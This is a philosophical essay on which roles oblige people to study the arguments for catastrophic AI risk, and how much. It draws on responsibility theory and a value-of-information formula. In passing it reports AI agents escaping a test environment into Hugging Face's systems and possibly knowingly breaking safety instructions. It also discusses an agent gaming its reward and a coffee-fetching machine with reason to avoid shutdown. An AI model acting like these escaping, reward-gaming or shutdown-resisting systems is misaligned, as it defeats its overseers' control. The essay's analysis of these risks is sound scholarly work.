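# Who is obliged to study the arguments for catastrophic AI risk, and how much

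## The case for catastrophic AI risk and what it means to engage with it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. The concern dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this idea remained theoretical for over half a century. Meanwhile, philosophers and computer scientists developed the concern into an argument with explicit premises. A machine learning researcher, the head of a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose models), a regulator, a journalist and a voter may have different obligations to study that argument, because they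 differ in what they know, what they control and who relies on them.

The question became pressing in the second half of 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping the incident gave no assurance that such agents could be kept under control. In September, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, echoed the claim, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Days later, the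 heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly called for a slowdown. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the call. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that Donald Trump wanted no guardrail beyond a strong and smart president, and that China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". The two governments still differ from each other. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described a White House set on minimal regulation, a divided Congress, and a China pursuing AI governance of its own. In November, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Because the authorities disagree, people can't settle the question simply by following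 them.

### The argument in four premises

The version that philosophers discuss most comes from Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and has six premises. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, manage with two. The number depends on how finely one cuts, and four premises are enough to locate most of the dispute:

1. Capability: companies may build AI systems that are more capable than people.
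2. Misalignment: the goals of those systems may differ from what people want.
3. Instrumental convergence: a wide range of goals gives a system reason to resist correction and to gain resources.
4. Loss of control: people may then be unable to regain control.

If all four hold, building such systems risks catastrophe. If any one fails, this route to catastrophe closes, which is why it matters to know which premise an objection attacks. It also means that the probabilities multiply:

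P(catastrophe by this route) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3)

Someone who gives each premise a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a result of about 6 percent. At 80 percent for each premise, the result is about 41 percent. This calculation leaves out other routes to catastrophe, chiefly people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats such misuse as a separate pathway.

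Cappelen and colleagues instead estimate the risk by listing the ways humanity might survive and asking how confident anyone can be that at least one will come true. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who commented on their paper, objected that such a list may omit ways of surviving, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle but doubted that the overestimate is large.

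The usual objection to the capability premise is that progress will stall. Some argue that enlarging language models will never produce the ability to plan, and others that developers will run out of human-written text to train on. The premise would also fail if a ban stopped everyone from building the systems. Others suspect that talk of superhuman AI is company hype. Conitzer grants that firms about to sell shares deserve scepticism but, as an ordinary user, asked a current AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, with no further help, though the resulting model was far weaker than the system that made it. Conitzer does not present this as more than thin evidence that machines will soon build better successors, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss as a marketing invention. The premise also does not require a single superhuman mind. Cappelen and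 colleagues point out that millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and its weapons could be dangerous enough.

Alignment, the subject of the second premise, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In one failure described in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), researchers rewarded an agent for minimising the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal in new surroundings. One that had learned to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when it was in a place full of keys.

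Thorstad accepts such cases but denies that they do much to support the argument. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would threaten nobody. The argument requires a system so badly misaligned that it would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals, and the known failures, many of them in very simple systems, are far less severe. Thorstad adds that language models understand human morality rather well. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right reasons.

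A system's answers in a chat window are weak evidence of how it behaves when it acts for long stretches with something to gain. The UN panel gives two readings of the Hugging Face incident. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions. If so, an agent may understand a rule and still break it. The more mundane one is that the people in charge overlooked basic cybersecurity. On either reading, there is still a large gap between cheating on a test and overthrowing humanity, and Thorstad asks believers to account for it.

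Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a standard example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine whose task is to fetch coffee. The machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Tarsney also gives a more exact version, which considers an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility and whose preferences over outcomes are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A means is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it.

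Power passes Tarsney's test to some degree under several definitions. The result may be less useful for prediction than one would hope, because often no one can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents people worry about.

Thorstad objects that an agent may not seek power even when power would be useful to it, and that an agent may seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. This seems right as far as it goes. However, much of the dispute then depends on the misalignment premise, because a badly misaligned system might lack the values that restrain Thorstad. Cappelen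 and colleagues concede that researchers are still investigating how strong instrumental convergence is. They suggest that it would be stronger if people treated AI systems harshly, for instance by constantly destroying and replacing them.

By the UN panel's definition, loss of control means that people can't count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. Critics have several objections to the premise that it could become permanent. One is that people will have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe, which Swoboda and colleagues call Checkpoints for Intervention. Another is that a world with many AI systems might be safer than one with a single system, because aligned systems could hold back the others. Critics also note that states with conflicting goals do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that peace between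 states rests partly on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable strength, and that humans might be unable to deter a far more powerful system.

Two further objections do not dispute any of the four premises. Some philosophers deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, which is a disagreement about value. A popular complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does today. This complaint is about where attention should go, so a person can make it while accepting every step of the argument.

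### Five grades of engagement

Engaging with an argument means studying it well enough to state it, assess it and answer it, whether or not one agrees. Few people do all of that with any argument, and it would be odd to demand it of everyone, so it helps to distinguish five grades of engagement.

1. Awareness: knowing that the argument exists. A person at this grade can report that some researchers fear losing control of advanced AI, but could not explain why they do.
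2. Statement: being able to set out the premises, and how they lead to the conclusion, in terms that a defender would accept. Someone who thinks the fear is of machines waking up and hating us has not got this far, because no premise mentions consciousness or hatred.
3. Replies: knowing the standard replies to common objections. A person at this grade may still believe that people could simply switch a dangerous system off, but knows that the instrumental convergence premise bears on exactly that.
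4. Assessment: judging for oneself how strong each premise is, after reading able people on both sides, and being able to name evidence that would change the verdict.
5. Answer: responding to the argument publicly or in one's decisions. A published critique counts, and so does a decision to delay a product, or to release it, for reasons that address the premises.

An hour with a good introduction is enough to become aware of the arguments and able to state them, and perhaps to learn some of the replies. Assessing them takes far longer, since the literature on instrumental convergence alone includes formal theorems. Even among specialists, basic familiarity is less common than one might expect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

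People can respond to an argument without understanding it, by mocking it online or by signing whatever an adviser gives them. Such a response does not reach the fifth grade, answer, which requires having assessed the argument first. An executive who assesses the argument carefully, finds it fairly strong, and then runs the company as though nobody had ever made it has reached only the grade of assessment.

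None of the grades requires agreement. Thorstad has set out the argument, examined its defences and published his reasons for finding them inadequate, so he engages at the highest grade while rejecting the conclusion. Tarsney defends the premise of instrumental convergence but says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. One can also engage while suspending judgement. The UN panel's brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

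Agreeing with the argument does not prove that someone has engaged with it. A person who fears extinction because admired colleagues do may be unable to state a single premise. Judging engagement by people's conclusions would count this person as engaged and Thorstad as not. It would also turn the demand to study the argument into a demand to believe it, which nobody could meet by finding a flaw. People can reasonably ask one another to look into the question, which is a duty to inquire. What they should believe afterwards depends on what they find.

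### Role responsibility and general responsibility

A duty to inquire can come from a role responsibility or a general one. A role responsibility is what a person must do because of a position they hold, such as doctor, editor or minister. A general responsibility is what everyone must do, such as avoid reckless or negligent harm.

Suppose a pharmacist hands a customer two medicines that are dangerous in combination. "I didn't know" is a poor excuse, because knowing which medicines interact is part of the job and the customer was relying on it. A passer-by who sees the customer leave may be just as ignorant but has done nothing wrong, because they never undertook to know about medicines and nobody was counting on them to. But if the customer asks whether the two are safe together, the passer-by must not say "yes, perfectly safe" on a guess. Everyone has that duty, with or without a licence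 or training, and the passer-by can meet it by admitting they don't know and suggesting the customer ask the pharmacist.

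## Deciding whether a role carries a duty to study a question

A duty to inquire can come from a role, as a pharmacist's duty to find out which medicines interact seems to. Such a duty requires only that people who neglect it are open to criticism in that role. Some philosophers doubt that there is also a duty to inquire in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. On their view, a person who believes what their present evidence supports meets every epistemic requirement, even if they have gathered very little evidence. Someone who has never read about catastrophic AI risk could then be beyond criticism as a thinker, but they might still be open to criticism as a pharmacist, a minister or an engineer.

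### The dispute over duties to inquire

Richard Feldman is a leading defender of evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence a person has at the time. Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, quotes a 2000 paper in which Feldman denies that evidentialism offers any guidance on which topics to investigate. For Feldman, the choice of topic depends on what interests you and on what would improve your life or other people's. He does think that people sometimes ought to gather more evidence, but only if a true belief on the subject would make a moral or prudential difference and more evidence is likely to improve their chances of getting it right. What else they could do with the time matters too. But Feldman regards all of these as moral or practical considerations that fall outside epistemology.

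Falbo agrees, and argues that epistemic norms never require anyone to inquire or do anything else. Suppose you are dining with a billionaire friend and have offered to cover the tip. You calculate that you owe $87, but your friend, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $91. The disagreement is a reason to stop being sure of your figure, but on Falbo's view it doesn't oblige you to check the sum, though some philosophers think it does. If your friend then offers to pay for everything and you both drop the question, nobody would call either of you irrational for not checking, because suspending judgement was enough. Falbo also describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then realises that she may be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing. She should stop trusting her calculation, but repeating it in the same condition would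 be pointless.

*The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (Friedman 2020) takes the opposite side ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry). Its central principle is that if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to do so. To learn how many windows the Chrysler Building has, you may have to stand outside and count for an hour, ignoring almost everything else you could learn on the street. Friedman considers this an epistemic norm because people who follow it get from ignorance to knowledge. Friedman thinks it would be odd for epistemology to cover what we do with information that happens to reach us but not how we get the information we need.

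McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues against Feldman on evidentialist grounds. Nobody can fit a belief to complex evidence without thinking it through, and thinking it through is sometimes a way of gathering more evidence. McWilliams concludes that evidentialists who tell people to fit their beliefs to their evidence must accept either some duties to inquire or an implausible account of what it is to have evidence.

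Neither argument gives a person who doesn't care about AI risk much reason to study it. Friedman's principle applies to those who already want or need an answer. McWilliams's applies to those who are forming a view, which would include the many people who have firm opinions about AI and know little about the arguments, but not someone who has no opinion and isn't seeking one.

Whichever side is right, a role can give someone a duty to study a question they don't care about. If Feldman and Falbo are right, the pharmacist's duty to learn about drug interactions is moral or professional, as they think duties to inquire are. If Friedman is right, the job gives the pharmacist a need to know about interactions, and the epistemic norm then requires taking the means to that knowledge. The difference doesn't matter to the customer, but it does affect what counts as an excuse. Falbo's diners escape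 criticism by suspending judgement, but a pharmacist who suspends judgement about whether two medicines interact and hands them over anyway is still open to criticism.

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier has said that nobody has a positive duty to consider everything. He is right, if only because studying one question leaves less time for others. Anyone who tells a stranger to read up on AI risk therefore has to explain why that person should study this question, given that there are thousands of other serious ones. The question's importance is not a sufficient reason, since it is equally important for everyone, but the person's job might be.

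### How a role adds a duty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "role-responsibility" for the specific duties that come with a distinctive place in a social organisation, either to look after other people's welfare or to advance the organisation's aims. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by Pulman, recounts his story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost the ship with everyone aboard. The captain's role made him responsible for the passengers' safety before anything went wrong, but he became causally responsible only when the ship went down. A captain who drinks through a voyage and gets home safely has still neglected his duty, and an engineer whose carelessness has not yet hurt anyone may have done the same.

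Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends go mountaineering and agree that one will take care of the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. But he did not think every task in a job was a responsibility. A soldier ordered to pick up a piece of litter has a duty to do it, but we would not normally call the litter his responsibility. Hart's best guess was that responsibilities are relatively complex or extensive duties that need care and attention over a long period. Keeping up with a body of knowledge is such a duty. Boxer would extend the idea to the role of moral agent, which every normal adult holds. That would blur the difference between the pharmacist and the passer-by, so keeping general responsibility separate is more useful.

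*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to the people and institutions that build AI systems. It divides role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and gives criteria for judging whether an assignment is appropriate. Whoever assigns the responsibility should state it clearly. It should suit the context and require effort in proportion to the need. The person should be able to carry it out with the abilities and support they have, so a human should not be expected, for example, to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. It should also not conflict with the person's other duties, as it would if an engineer could deliver a product on time only by neglecting its safety. An instruction to "take AI risk seriously" is not clear enough to meet these criteria. If a manager gives it to a junior engineer and allows no time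 for reading, the engineer may also be unable to carry it out.

Philosophers disagree about why holding a role binds anyone morally. Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation in 1994 as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, takes its content from the role's function and draws its force from the role itself. He counted citizen and sister as such roles, as well as bus driver. He was attacking what he called the standard view, which holds that people acquire role obligations by signing up for them and that obligations nobody signed up for are dubious. Simmons replies in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (2000) that the standard view, properly described, is standard because it is true. He argues that an institution doesn't give anyone a moral reason to perform duties merely by attaching them to a position. The reason has to come from outside the institution,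 and the clearest example is a promise.

The two views give the same answer for most of the roles that matter here. People choose to run AI companies or work in machine learning laboratories, and they accept the duties that go with those jobs, so Simmons can agree that they have obligations. The disagreement matters more for citizens, since most of them never chose the position. Even someone who agrees with Simmons about what makes obligations binding can use Hardimon's definition to work out a role's duties from its purpose when the job description doesn't specify them.

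An employer cannot create a moral duty just by announcing one. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, notes that institutions claim obligations for their members that are not genuine moral ones. A genuine obligation must at least be consistent with treating everyone's life as equally valuable, including the life of the person who bears it. A company might tell its engineers that loyalty requires them not to ask whether the product could kill people. The company may consider this part of the job, but the supposed obligation would fail Moreau's condition.

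### When someone should have known

To get from a duty to do a job to a duty to know something, we need a further step, and Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, supplies it. According to Goldberg, a person should have known a fact when three conditions hold:

1. Other people have, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what the person knows or has looked into.
2. The person could meet that expectation only by knowing the fact.
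3. The person does not know it.

A legitimate expectation is something others are entitled to count on. Goldberg traces such entitlements mainly to taking part in a legitimate social practice, such as medicine, and to the more general moral and epistemic demands that people make of one another. He regards the definition as uncontroversial. His controversial claim is that all three conditions can hold even when nothing in the person's own evidence would have revealed the fact.

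Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, explains Goldberg's view with the example of a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers and has missed the widely available evidence that bacteria cause them. The first condition holds because patients are entitled to expect a practising doctor to keep up with the medical literature, whatever it contains, even if they know nothing about ulcers. The second holds because a doctor who had done the reading would know about the bacteria. The third holds because this doctor doesn't know about them, and having old textbooks that all blamed stress is no excuse.

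A researcher at a frontier AI company might train agents to carry out long tasks without ever having looked at the arguments about loss of control. Goldberg's conditions can support a duty for this researcher to know that there is a serious argument for fearing loss of control, what premises it rests on, and that agents have already broken out of a test environment, since these are all facts. The conditions cannot support a duty to accept the argument, because people can know only what is true, and nobody has established that AI will cause a catastrophe.

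The third condition is the easiest to meet, since Field found that most AI experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. Whether someone meets the second condition depends on their job. Someone who tests whether agents accept correction needs to know why an agent might not, or the tests will miss the cases that matter. A colleague who works on image compression can do everything that others rely on them for without having heard of the problem. AI researchers' jobs therefore vary too much for one answer to apply to all of them.

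The first condition is the hardest to apply. Patients know roughly what to expect of doctors because medicine has a common training, examinations and licences. Machine learning requires no licence, and people come to it from physics or statistics, or teach themselves. Users who give an agent access to their email may hope that somebody at the company understands how agents go wrong, but it is harder to say that they are entitled to expect this of a particular researcher.

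Perhaps the public is entitled to expect the company to study the arguments. Goldberg considers a city in which the public bins need emptying but no sanitation worker has seen them. Arguably, the Sanitation Department should have known, even though no individual worker should have. He leaves open how such group ignorance works, but the idea fits AI companies well. The public may expect that someone at the company has studied the arguments and has the authority to act on them. An engineer could then be blameless while the company is not, and whoever decides which questions the staff study would bear more responsibility than the staff.

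Goldberg separates the claim that someone should have known from the claim that they are to blame. In a note to *Should have known*, he considers the objection that his account breaks the rule that "ought" implies "can", because a person might have had no reasonable way of finding out. He replies that this "should" often reflects what others rightly expect, and that he sees no reason to limit such expectations to what the person could manage. This is compatible with the requirement from Porter and colleagues that a responsibility be achievable, because they ask whether it makes sense to give someone a responsibility, while Goldberg asks whether someone has let down the people who relied on them. A new hire who takes over a safety team on Monday and misses a known danger on Tuesday may have let people down without deserving blame.

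Professional expectations can apply even when a person has good reason to think there is nothing new to learn. Matheson's *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* discusses Goldberg's case of Minh, who has to know an area of law for a lawsuit. Minh studied it thoroughly a year ago, knows that it rarely changes, and has been told by a trusted colleague that it hasn't changed since. In fact, it has changed in an important way. Minh's belief that the law is the same fits the evidence Minh has, but Minh was still supposed to check, even without grounds for suspicion. An engineer who read the case for AI risk carefully in 2023 and has not looked at it since is in a similar position, except that AI has changed much more than Minh's area of law.

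In *Normative expectations in epistemology*, Goldberg (2021) thinks that a failure like Minh's can leave the belief itself unjustified. He calls this normative defeat and prefers this view to the alternatives, though he does not claim to have vindicated it. Matheson would rather say that the belief is justified by the evidence Minh had but lacks "robust justification", which also requires responsible evidence-gathering. In one of Matheson's examples, Sally does everything she can to avoid learning the score of a football game, but she comes to know it when a spiteful friend blurts it out. Similarly, a person who dismisses the arguments for AI risk unread might turn out to be right, and might even know it because somebody reliable told them. But if their job required them to study the arguments, they have still failed to do so.

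Some professional standards require more than knowledge. A mother may know that strawberries give her son a rash. A scientist who wants to publish the same finding about children in general has to take precautions against bias, often including a double-blind trial, in which neither the families nor the experimenters know who received what. It would be absurd to demand that of the mother. Similarly, an engineer may know from daily use that a model stops when told to, but a safety report that others will rely on requires more. The engineer would also need to have looked for conditions under which the model does not stop, and the arguments about instrumental convergence give some idea of where to look.

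### What makes an expectation legitimate

Goldberg's account depends heavily on the word "legitimate", and Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, asks what makes an expectation legitimate. Suppose Professor X always returns her referee reports within a week. Anyone who knows this can reasonably expect the next one within a week too. If it comes late, she has missed her own target but has not broken any rule, and the editor has no complaint, because the expectation was only a good prediction. Goldberg recognizes this difference, noting that most soccer players run fast but the rules of soccer don't entitle anyone to demand it. But Benton thinks Goldberg still needs to explain which practices produce real entitlements and how they do it.

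Benton quotes Goldberg's answer, which is roughly that people constantly rely on one another for information, and that this would be irrational if they weren't entitled to expect certain things of one another. Since it isn't irrational, they are entitled. This has some appeal as a general defence of trust, but it doesn't settle which expectations anyone may have of an AI researcher. Many people probably assume that those who build AI understand its dangers, but they may be predicting this from the builders' general cleverness, as an editor predicts Professor X's next report.

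Comparing the pharmacist with Professor X suggests what to look for: the pharmacist invites customers to rely on the pharmacy, they cannot easily check for themselves, and they may be badly hurt if the pharmacist is ignorant. Professor X never promised a report in a week, and a late one hurts nobody much. If she had promised, the editor would have a complaint. Someone who invites reliance, or knowingly profits from it, cannot easily claim later that the expectation was only a prediction. By this standard, a company that tells customers its agents are safe to use unsupervised has given them an entitlement, while a graduate student who posts code online with a warning that it is experimental probably has not.

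People can also take on a duty by speaking. Benton notes that many philosophers think you should assert something only if you know it. If you flatly assert a falsehood, others can fairly object that you should have known what you were talking about. Benton offers this as a difficulty for Goldberg, because the objection is fair even though no amount of study would let you know something false. An engineer who works on image compression has no evident duty to study AI risk, but acquires one by telling a newspaper that the whole subject is nonsense, a duty the engineer could avoid by saying less.

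### If the field never expected it

Simion objects to Goldberg's view on the grounds that social practices can be bad. Goldberg explains what people ought to believe by what others may expect of them, and explains those expectations by practices of sharing information and acting together. Simion imagines a society that has no practice of sharing information about sexual assault. On Goldberg's account, nobody there could legitimately expect anyone to take in what victims report, so ignoring the reports would be no failing. If the society also had a practice of distrusting victims, people would even be entitled to disregard them. A society could then weaken the standing of victims' testimony just by becoming more sexist, which cannot be right. Goldberg might insist that practices of sharing information support expectations on every subject, but Simion replies that legitimate expectations vary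 with the surroundings. For example, it is fair to expect people in Eastern Europe to know a lot about the region's history, but less fair to expect this of people in Canada.

The objection applies almost unchanged to AI. Suppose AI courses left out the arguments for catastrophic risk, conferences didn't require researchers to know them, and senior people treated them as science fiction. Then researchers who didn't study the arguments would have violated no professional expectation, and the field could have excused its members from the question by ignoring it. Field's survey suggests that something like this may be true of large parts of AI research.

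This may well succeed as an argument about what the profession expected, but it does not follow that researchers owe nothing. Goldberg's other source of legitimate expectations is morality, and moral duties do not depend on what a profession already expects. Anyone who handles something that could hurt others ought to find out how it might do so. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas has argued that scientists are not exempt from this general responsibility. If every chemist in a town stored explosives next to the school, the neighbours would have a legitimate complaint against each of them, even if the practice were normal among chemists.

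Simion also rejects the moral explanation, partly because it conflicts with widely accepted views about what people must be aware of before we can morally blame them. We usually don't blame people for failing to look into a danger they had no inkling of. But she is asking what is wrong with the beliefs of people who resist evidence, and a duty to inquire can exist even if it doesn't explain that. Her point about blame does help show when the duty began. In 2005 a researcher could, through no fault of their own, have had no idea that anyone worried about losing control of AI. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the public calls for a slowdown from the heads of three AI companies, it is much harder to have missed the worry, and anyone who has heard of it has a reason to ask whether it bears on their own work.

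A role can also carry a duty that the profession has overlooked. In *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, Collins distinguishes the demands that other people impose on a role-holder from those that follow from the role's fundamental purpose. That purpose comes from the fundamental purpose of the organisation, which it could not lose without becoming a different organisation. A bank may push its financial advisers to sell high-risk investments. But the bank's fundamental purpose is to provide satisfactory financial services, so an adviser's fundamental obligation is to give sound advice. When sales targets get in the way of sound advice, the adviser is obliged to challenge them. According to Collins, this obligation is part of the role, so an adviser who objects to a superior, or in extreme cases goes to the press, is still doing the job.

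Collins admits that people usually have good reason to go along with what their organisation asks. In a large organisation nobody can know what everyone else is doing, and it would often be arrogant to assume that the system has failed. That reason weakens when someone learns that colleagues, or the whole organisation, are acting badly. Suppose a manager at an AI company tells an engineer to leave questions about loss of control to the safety team. This is usually a sensible division of labour. But if the engineer learns that the safety team has no access to the system they are meant to study, the instruction no longer serves its purpose, and the engineer has a reason to ask who is doing the work and to press for someone to do it.

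An AI company's fundamental purpose is open to dispute. If it is profit, the role would seem to demand only profitable behaviour. Collins answers that even defenders of the profit motive, such as Milton Friedman, do not extend it to lying, forgery and theft. Pursuing profit is legitimate only within a system that protects certain basic rights, and the limits of that system become part of the role. Collins adds that an organisation capable of moral reasoning is bound by moral limits whatever its purpose. If an organisation is incapable of moral reasoning, as some criminal gangs may be, we should doubt whether its members have any reason to perform their roles. This answer seems good enough to rule out an obligation to stay ignorant of a danger to the public. It is less clear that it creates an obligation to study the danger, because respecting people's rights while making money might require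 an engineer only to avoid known hazards. An obligation to study would then rest more on the general duty of care than on the role.

### A written duty to inquire

Most of the duties discussed so far are unwritten, which makes them hard to apply, but lawyers in the United States have a written one. In 2020 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 491, which interprets the rule that a lawyer must not help a client do something the lawyer knows to be criminal or fraudulent. Such a rule might tempt a lawyer to avoid finding out what the client is doing. The opinion rules this out for legal work outside the courtroom, such as setting up companies or buying property.

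Lawyers must inquire further when the facts they already know create a high probability that a client wants to use their services for crime or fraud, but they need not investigate every client. If a lawyer who knows such facts makes no reasonable inquiry, the opinion treats the failure as wilful blindness, which counts as actual knowledge under the rule. The lawyer therefore cannot plead ignorance or, like Falbo's diners, suspend judgement. If the client refuses to provide the information, or asks the lawyer not to look into whether the deal is legal, the lawyer should turn the work down or withdraw.

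The trigger would have to change for AI, because few engineers know facts that make a catastrophe highly probable, and a duty with the same threshold would bind hardly any of them. But the threshold suits its purpose of deciding when a lawyer counts as knowingly helping with a crime. Lawyers also have separate duties of competence and diligence, which can require them to inquire even when nobody suspects a fraud. Deciding how low the threshold should be when the possible harm is much greater than fraud is part of deciding how much study a role requires.

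The treatment of deliberate blindness carries over better. Suppose the head of an AI company has read one alarming internal report and tells staff not to send any more, so that nobody can later show what the company knew. This person understood enough to see that an inquiry might have unwelcome results, and arranged not to make one. It would be strange if this made them less blameworthy than a colleague who read everything and made an honest mistake. Someone who has never come across the subject, or who has looked at it briefly and decided in good faith that it does not affect their work, is not deliberately blind in this way.

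### A test for any role

Three questions decide whether a role carries a duty to study the arguments about AI risk, or any other question:

1. Who relies on the person in this role? Count people who are entitled to rely on them, because the role-holder or the institution has invited it, or because they would bear the harm and cannot protect themselves. Leave out people who are merely predicting what the person will do.
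2. What do they rely on the person for? The job description is a start, but if it is silent or perverse, look at what the role is for.
3. What must the person know to meet that reliance? If they could do everything others are entitled to count on without knowing the arguments, the role carries no duty to study them.

An underwriter who insures businesses against damage done by their AI agents has to judge how likely such damage is and how bad it could get. The insurer relies on that judgment, and so, less directly, do the policyholders, who need the company to be solvent when they claim. Nobody can make that judgment without knowing how agents come to break rules and evade control, so the role carries a duty to study that part of the case for catastrophic risk. The duty probably doesn't extend to the literature on human extinction, because the insurer would have no claims to pay after an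 extinction. A translator who works on novels about robots has no such duty, because readers rely on the translator for the prose, which the translator can get right without knowing anything about AI. But if the translator adds an afterword assuring readers that the danger is imaginary, readers will also be relying on the translator's judgment of the danger.

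## Working out how much study a role requires

The head of an AI company and an engineer who works there may both have a duty to study the arguments about catastrophic risk, but one may owe a hundred hours and the other an afternoon. In her work on injustices that many people help to produce, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young used one principle to identify who bears responsibility and another to decide what each of them should do about it (Gunnemyr 2020, *Why the social connection model fails*). Under the second principle, what a person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Interest does little to distinguish roles in the case of AI, because almost everyone has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

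### What makes the duty larger or smaller

Five factors determine how much someone is obliged to study: their influence over the outcome, their competence to judge, the time and effort study would take, whether someone else could do it, and how many people rely on them. Together, these factors settle, for instance, whether the person only needs to be able to state the argument or must also assess it.

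There is a reason not to merge the first three into one idea, capacity. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) reports an objection from the philosopher David Miller that capacity mixes up how effective a person would be with how much they would have to give up to help. The idea that those who can do the most have the strongest duty seems right for the best swimmer on a beach where a child is drowning. But the head of an AI company, who has enormous influence, gives up an hour of running the company, including its security, for every hour of reading. A doctoral student might give up little by reading for a month, but would affect almost nothing.

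A substitute reduces the duty to study only if the substitute actually does the studying. If each of ten board members assumes that one of the others has read the safety reports, perhaps nobody has. Some parts of the job also can't be delegated. A chief executive can ask staff to read and summarise the literature, but still has to understand the summary well enough to decide what to do about it.

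The number of people who rely on someone matters because more people stand to lose if that person is careless. *Do Your Homework!* defends a related idea about beliefs concerning other people. If you hear a rumour that a colleague was once caught driving drunk, you owe it to him to look into it before believing it, though you would owe him no inquiry before believing that he had bought a dog. The colleague's right to this inquiry is weak, in the sense that other duties can override it, and the burden of the inquiry should be proportionate. The paper also suggests that you have inquired enough when you can answer the most demanding reasonable objections of the person concerned. A regulator who approves an AI system could adapt this test by asking whether they could answer the people a mistake would affect.

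### A formula for the value of study

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning more before making it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, explain it with an ice-cream seller who can rent a beach stall for $10. He will make $50 before rent if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks each equally likely. Renting the stall is worth $15 on average. With a perfect forecast, he would rent only on sunny days and make $20 on average, so the forecast is worth $5. A forecast that is right 90 percent of the time is worth $2.50. A forecast is worth nothing to him if he would rent the stall whatever it predicted.

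Studying AI risk works in a similar way. Let c be the chance that study changes a decision, and q the chance that the change is an improvement. Assume that a good change lowers the probability of catastrophe by d and that a bad one raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction in probability is then c × [q × d − (1 − q) × d], which simplifies to c × (2q − 1) × d. Multiplying by L, the loss if the catastrophe happens, gives:

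Expected benefit of study = c × (2q − 1) × d × L

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them except the world's population. L is 8 billion lives throughout.

| Person | c | q | d | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 8,000 |
| Citizen | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0000000001 | 0.008 |
| Anyone at all | any | 0.5 | any | 0 |

Studying the arguments gives the company head a one in twenty chance of changing a decision, and the change is only slightly more likely to be for the better than for the worse. The expected benefit is still 8,000 lives, because the decision could shift the probability of catastrophe by one in ten thousand. The citizen's decisions matter a million times less, so the expected benefit is proportionally smaller. If q, the probability that a change is for the better, is 0.5, study has no expected benefit even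 for someone who controls the whole industry.

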